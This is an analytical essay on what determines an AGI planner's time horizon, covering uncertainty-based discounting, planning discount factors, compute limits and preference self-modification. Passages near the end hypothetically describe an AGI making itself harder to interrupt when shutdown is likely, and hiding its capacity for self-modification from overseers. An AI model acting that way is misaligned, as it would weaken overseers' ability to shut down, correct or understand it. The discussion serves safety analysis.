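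## If the discount factor does not set the horizon, what would?

Suppose a brain-like AGI's planner has no discount factor, so it scores imagined outcomes with no penalty for delay. The AGI still wouldn't plan for the next century as readily as for next week, because it can't foresee the next century nearly as well. Uncertainty alone could make it behave as if it discounted the future.

### How uncertainty can look like impatience

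In *Myopia and Discounting* (2022), the economists Gabaix and Laibson model a perfectly patient agent, so a reward in 50 years matters to it as much as the same reward today. The agent doesn't know how good a future reward will be, so it estimates this by mental simulation. The simulations are right on average, but they get noisier the further away the reward is.

The agent also has a *prior*, a belief about how good rewards of that kind usually are. The vacation planner, for instance, has some idea of what beach weeks are like before she pictures this one. Let the prior have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$, and let the simulation give the answer $s$ with noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is an average that weights each by the inverse of its variance:

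$$\hat u = \frac{\mu/\sigma_u^2 + s/\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{1/\sigma_u^2 + 1/\sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \mu + D\,(s-\mu), \qquad D = \frac{1}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_u^2}$$

When the simulation is precise, $D$ is close to 1 and the agent believes what it pictures. When the simulation is very noisy, $D$ is close to 0 and the agent relies on its prior.

Now let the noise variance grow in proportion to the delay $t$. Then

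$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the noise variance added per year, divided by the variance of the prior. (It is unrelated to the learning rate in TD learning.) If the prior mean is zero, the agent's estimate is on average $D(t)$ times the true reward. This is the hyperbolic discount formula again, and someone who saw only the agent's choices would conclude that it was impatient.

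With $\alpha = 0.1$ per year, a reward of 100 looks like 50 when it is 10 years away and like 10 when it is 90 years away. If a better world model cuts the noise variance to a tenth, $\alpha$ falls to 0.01. The reward then looks like 53 at 90 years and 50 at 100 years, so the agent's effective horizon has grown tenfold without any change to gamma.

The discounted planner described earlier took 1 unit now even though it knew for certain that 1,000 units would arrive in 1,000 steps. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would wait, because certainty removes the noise that makes it mark rewards down. The agent's horizon can therefore differ from one outcome to the next. It might give full weight to an eclipse in 2081 and almost none to the price of land that year.

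An agent can reduce noise by simulating an event $n$ times and averaging the answers, which divides the variance by $n$. Gabaix and Laibson offer this as one reason more intelligent agents would seem more patient, and they cite studies in which people with higher IQ scores discount less. But averaging reduces only errors that differ between runs. It won't correct a false belief about how cities grow if every run relies on that belief.

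The gain from a better model also depends heavily on how fast the noise grows. Gabaix and Laibson show that the agent would discount exponentially if its noise variance grew exponentially, an assumption they call "heroic". The assumption is more plausible for systems in which small errors multiply, such as the weather. The table compares the two cases for an agent that starts out giving half weight to a reward 10 years away.

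| Noise variance | Delay at half weight, noise proportional to delay | Delay at half weight, noise growing exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 10 years |
| One tenth | 100 years | 35 years |
| One hundredth | 1,000 years | 67 years |
| One thousandth | 10,000 years | 100 years |

In the right-hand column, each tenfold improvement adds only 25 to 33 years. An AGI with an excellent world model might therefore predict astronomical events centuries ahead, but political events only a little further ahead than people can.

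The model also assumes that the agent knows how noisy its simulations are. An overconfident agent would treat its simulations as exact, so $D$ would be 1 at every delay. It would act on its predictions about the far future with full confidence, and they would often be wrong. An agent could therefore have a long effective horizon either because its world model is good or because it is overconfident.

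Finally, an outcome's perceived value shrinks to zero with distance only if the prior mean is zero. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, the prior mean is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. An outcome worth 0.5 then looks better the further away it is, because the agent expects it to be typical. An outcome worth −1 looks neutral 10 years away and looks worth +0.5 30 years away. The agent misjudges distant disasters because it can't tell them from ordinary events, rather than because it doesn't care about them.

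### Why a designer might shorten the horizon

Reinforcement-learning researchers have found a different link between model quality and the horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The task supplies $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which is used to measure how well the agent has done, and the designer chooses $\gamma$, which the agent uses to plan. The two should be equal if the agent's model is perfect, but if the agent has estimated its model from limited data, planning with a lower $\gamma$ can lead to better behavior, even as measured with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

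They explain this as *overfitting*, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. When gamma is 0, the only best way of behaving is to take the largest immediate reward (unless there are ties). As gamma rises, more ways of behaving become best under some possible model of the world. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, their theorem shows that at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ways of behaving can be best once gamma is high enough. An agent that chooses among so many with little data may well pick one that is best only under its own mistaken model.

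Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $n$ is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each situation. $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the situations and actions, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ counts the ways of behaving that could be best at that gamma, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term is the loss from shortsightedness, which disappears when $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data but rises steeply with gamma, because raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ by 100.

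The formula explains the direction of the effect but can't be used to choose gamma. With ten situations, two actions, 20 samples of each and a 5% chance of failure, the second term exceeds 8,000 times $R_{\max}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, although no agent could lose more than 100 times $R_{\max}$ in that problem.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, and gave the agents 5 to 50 short runs of experience. As the planning gamma rose, the loss tended to fall and then rise, and the best gamma was higher when the agent had more data.

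*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extended this to an agent that meets 15 related tasks in turn and carries over what it has learned. In each task, the agent got only five samples of each action in each situation. The best planning gamma rose from below 0.5 after a few tasks to above 0.7 after more, while $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ stayed at 0.99. When the tasks had little in common, the best planning gamma stayed at about 0.5.

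They also tested rules for raising gamma as data accumulates. One rule, adapted from earlier work, sets $\gamma = 1 - 1/T^{1/5}$, where $T$ measures how much relevant data the agent has. The agent's discount horizon is then the fifth root of $T$, so a tenfold longer horizon requires 100,000 times as much data. Agents that followed this rule did better than agents that always planned with a gamma of 0.99, and after enough tasks they also did better than agents that used the best single gamma chosen in hindsight.

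Looking too many steps ahead causes the same trouble. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test that varied only how many steps a planner imagined with its learned world model. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of them were 9% to 86% lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as much computation. Looking further ahead helped until the accumulated errors outweighed the benefit.

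These results resemble Gabaix and Laibson's, since both connect a poor model with a short horizon and more data with a longer one. But Gabaix and Laibson's agent allows for its own errors. In making its best estimate, it automatically gives less weight to distant forecasts because they are less reliable. Jiang and colleagues' agent treats its estimated model as true, so the designer has to protect it from that model's errors by lowering gamma.

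The two agents also differ in how they respond to a better model. Gabaix and Laibson's agent becomes more farsighted on its own, while the other keeps planning with a gamma of 0.5 unless someone raises it. If the builders of a brain-like AGI chose a low gamma to limit early errors, and the planner used it, they would have a reason to raise it later. An AGI that allowed for its own errors would need no such adjustment, and its builders might not notice its horizon growing.

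For any problem with finitely many situations and actions, there is a value of gamma above which the best behavior is always the same. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) describes this threshold, called the *Blackwell discount factor*. In the example of the three roads, it is 10/11, because every higher gamma favors the third road. If the agent's actions don't affect which situations come next, gamma can be 0 without any loss. The paper's results also suggest that a short horizon may help more when the agent can't observe its whole situation, as in most practical problems.

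### What comes to mind, and at what cost

An agent can respond only to consequences it thinks of. In a second version of Gabaix and Laibson's model, a future event has $N$ separate features and the agent thinks of $n$ of them. On average, the agent then responds to a change in the event's value as if the event had a weight of $n/N$.

Suppose a vacation has 20 features that matter, such as the weather, the food and the company, and that picturing one feature takes one unit of mental effort for each month ahead. A planner with 60 units can picture all 20 features of a trip three months away but only 5 features of a trip a year away, so she gives the later trip a weight of 25%. With 120 units, she would give full weight to trips up to six months ahead. In this version, the horizon depends on how much thinking the agent can do. It should grow with computing power, and also with the stakes if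 the agent thinks harder about decisions that matter more.

Brute-force search is a less efficient way to look ahead. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) considers the fewest steps, $W$, that a planner must look ahead to choose perfectly. It gives an upper limit of $T^2A^W$ on the experience a suitable algorithm needs, where $T$ is the length of the task and $A$ is the number of actions at each step. With ten actions, each extra step of foresight multiplies this limit by ten, so a thousand times as much experience allows only three more steps.

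If a brain-like AGI had to plan in steps of 0.3 seconds, search effort would limit it to planning a few seconds ahead. But the vacation planner's jump from the passport office to the beach is a single step. When an agent plans with such concepts, the search effort depends on the number of thoughts in the plan, not the time the plan takes. Planning to grow a forest by planting acorns therefore takes less search than a game of chess, even though the forest takes much longer.

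### Interruptions and deadlines

A patient agent will also give less weight to a later reward if something might prevent it from arriving. A constant risk affects the agent's choices just as exponential discounting would, as with the person who thought her 25 euros might never be paid.

The discount rate seems to fall with delay if the agent doesn't know how risky its plan is. Suppose it thinks the plan's chance of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year. The plan then has about a 39% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 18% if the chance of failure were fixed at the average, 5.5% a year. A plan that has already lasted for decades probably has the lower risk.

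Overseers could create this kind of risk by shutting down or retraining an AGI often and unpredictably. The risk would discourage plans that need the AGI's continued attention, but not plans that can finish without it. For example, an AGI that has planted acorns can expect an oak forest in 2126 even if someone switches it off. The risk also gives the AGI a reason to make itself harder to interrupt. An ordinary discount factor doesn't, because the AGI can't change it by defending itself.

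Builders could instead write a time span into the goal. *Time Consistent Discounting* compares two ways to do this. An agent with a *fixed lifetime* counts every reward up to a certain date and none afterwards. Its remaining horizon shrinks as the date approaches, but it never has a reason to change its plan. An agent with a *constant horizon* always counts rewards over the next $H$ steps, so its cutoff moves forward with each step.

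The second design can leave an agent with no reward at all. In the paper's example, an agent can collect a reward at any step, after which there is nothing more to gain. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the next two steps sees that waiting one step is better, and plans to collect 2/3. When that step comes, it sees that it could get 3/4 one step later, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would wait twice and take the 3/4, because the 4/5 available one step later is worth less than 3/4 after discounting.

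### Would a capable agent keep a short horizon?

Even if builders gave an AGI a short horizon, that horizon might not stay short. Participants in an online debate disagreed about whether an agent can be very good at planning and still care little about the future.

One side saw nothing strange in the combination. Their example was a machine that wants paperclips as soon as possible and would take one now over a hundred in a minute. They appealed to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Such a machine would know that a rock will still be there next year but wouldn't care. One participant added that plenty of smart people are shortsighted.

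The other side granted that such an agent was possible but called it "very unnatural". Even an agent that cares only about the next minute will find it useful to think of a rock as permanent, so it will learn about much longer stretches of time. The skills needed to make things happen also carry over from one timescale to another. Its main claim was that nobody knows how to separate caring from thinking and modeling. If you searched through possible programs, it argued, the first thousand that could think about the long term would also care about it.

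The rock example shows only that a shortsighted agent would have long-term knowledge. The discounted planner with a perfect world model has all the long-term knowledge it could need, and it still turns down the later reward. So knowing about the long term can in principle be separated from caring about it, and a step-by-step planner separates them with a single multiplication by the discount factor.

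The claim about the first thousand programs is harder to assess because its proponent gave no evidence for it, but it is more plausible for a brain-like AGI than for a textbook agent. A brain-like AGI would judge a thought by the concepts in it, and it would use the same concept of a working laser for today's laser and for one ten years from now. It would care about both by default, and would need something extra that responds to the date to care only about today's.

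A third view in the debate was that a rational agent should end up with a discount rate that matches reality, such as the interest rate. This is partly right when the agent can borrow. Suppose an AGI's discount factor is 0.5 per year, and a project would cost it 100 dollars now and pay 150 in a year. The AGI values the 150 at 75 dollars today, so it should refuse. But if someone will lend to it at 5%, it can borrow about 143 dollars against the 150, pay for the project and spend the remaining 43 at once. Its discount factor hasn't changed, but it now makes every investment that returns more than the interest rate. This works only for rewards that money can buy, and only if the lender looks ahead on the AGI's behalf.

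An impatient AGI that could rewrite its own preferences wouldn't usually make itself patient. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains that an agent has to judge such a change by its current preferences. A machine that wants paperclips would reject a switch to wanting thumbtacks because it would lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, an exponential discounter would expect a more patient successor to give up rewards this week for rewards next year, which is a loss by its current preferences.

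Miller and colleagues describe an important exception, in which an agent may gain by changing its preferences because other agents can at least partly observe them and will treat it better as a result. For example, an impatient AGI has little reason to keep a promise once it has received what it wanted in return, so others may refuse to deal with it. If becoming more patient would win their trust soon enough, the AGI should do it even by its current, impatient preferences. Miller and colleagues also suggest that in a highly competitive environment, agents might converge on nearly the same preferences, those best suited to survival. They don't discuss discounting, but an agent that ignored next year probably wouldn't survive long among agents that planned for it.

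### Agents that can't trust their later selves

The argument that an impatient agent would stay impatient applies to exponential discounting. *Time Consistent Discounting* describes a classic result that, if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes an agent change its plans. With any other kind, the agent knows that it will later prefer a different plan.

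*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that gives a reward $t$ days away the weight $1/(1+t)$. On Tuesday it must choose between 16 dollars that day and 30 dollars on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 dollars are worth 8 to it and the 30 are worth 10, so it hopes to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

Economists would still call this agent rational, because at every moment it does what it most prefers. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI could easily turn out this way. If its preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will probably be inconsistent over time, since most ways of discounting are. If they come from human preferences, they may inherit the inconsistency. A brain-like AGI could acquire it in another way. Masset and colleagues' dopamine recordings suggested that a brain may contain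 many exponential discount factors, and the average of the resulting discount curves isn't exponential.

An agent like this has a reason to rewrite its preferences, because its later self will otherwise spoil its plans. Miller and Yampolskiy propose changing the weight to

$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

where $m$ is the time since the change. On Tuesday $m$ is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, exactly as on Monday, and the agent waits.

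Miller and Yampolskiy don't mention that this repair makes the agent more patient every day. If the agent commits itself to Monday's preferences, then $m$ days later it gives a reward $t$ days away the weight $(1+m)/(1+m+t)$ compared with a reward that day. This weight is one half when $t = 1+m$. At first, the agent gives half weight to a reward one day away. After a year, it gives half weight to a reward 366 days away, and after ten years, to one about ten years away. A short horizon would therefore be stable in an exponential discounter but not in a hyperbolic one that could edit its preferences like this.

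Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make the change. Its creators may have prevented the change, or the AGI may directly dislike altering its preferences. It may also hold off so that its overseers don't find out that it can modify itself. An AGI in a race to capture resources might not want to spend the few nanoseconds the change would take.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the AGI could also control its later self by leaving it with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that following the earlier plan is safer than making a new one. This would be risky, and it would fail if the later self faced more situations than the earlier one could plan for. But it may suit a brain-like AGI better than the repair, because such an AGI would have no discounting formula to edit, only learned values and the rules that train them. Miller and Yampolskiy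 urge programmers who can choose an AGI's preferences to pick consistent ones, so that there is only one set to align.

An agent can reverse its choices without having this problem, as Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent does. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ per year and the agent must choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes six years later. When the smaller reward is 20 years away, the agent values them at 3.3 and 4.2 on average and prefers to wait. When the smaller reward is due, it values them at 10 and 9.4 and takes the 10.

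Gabaix and Laibson's agent has no wish to restrict its later choices, because it expects its later self to want the same things and to know more. Overseers could therefore tell the two kinds of agent apart by improving their forecasts and by offering to limit their options. Better forecasts would make Gabaix and Laibson's agent more patient, while Miller and Yampolskiy's would stay just as impatient even with perfect forecasts. Only Miller and Yampolskiy's agent would give something up on Monday to remove its own choice on Tuesday.
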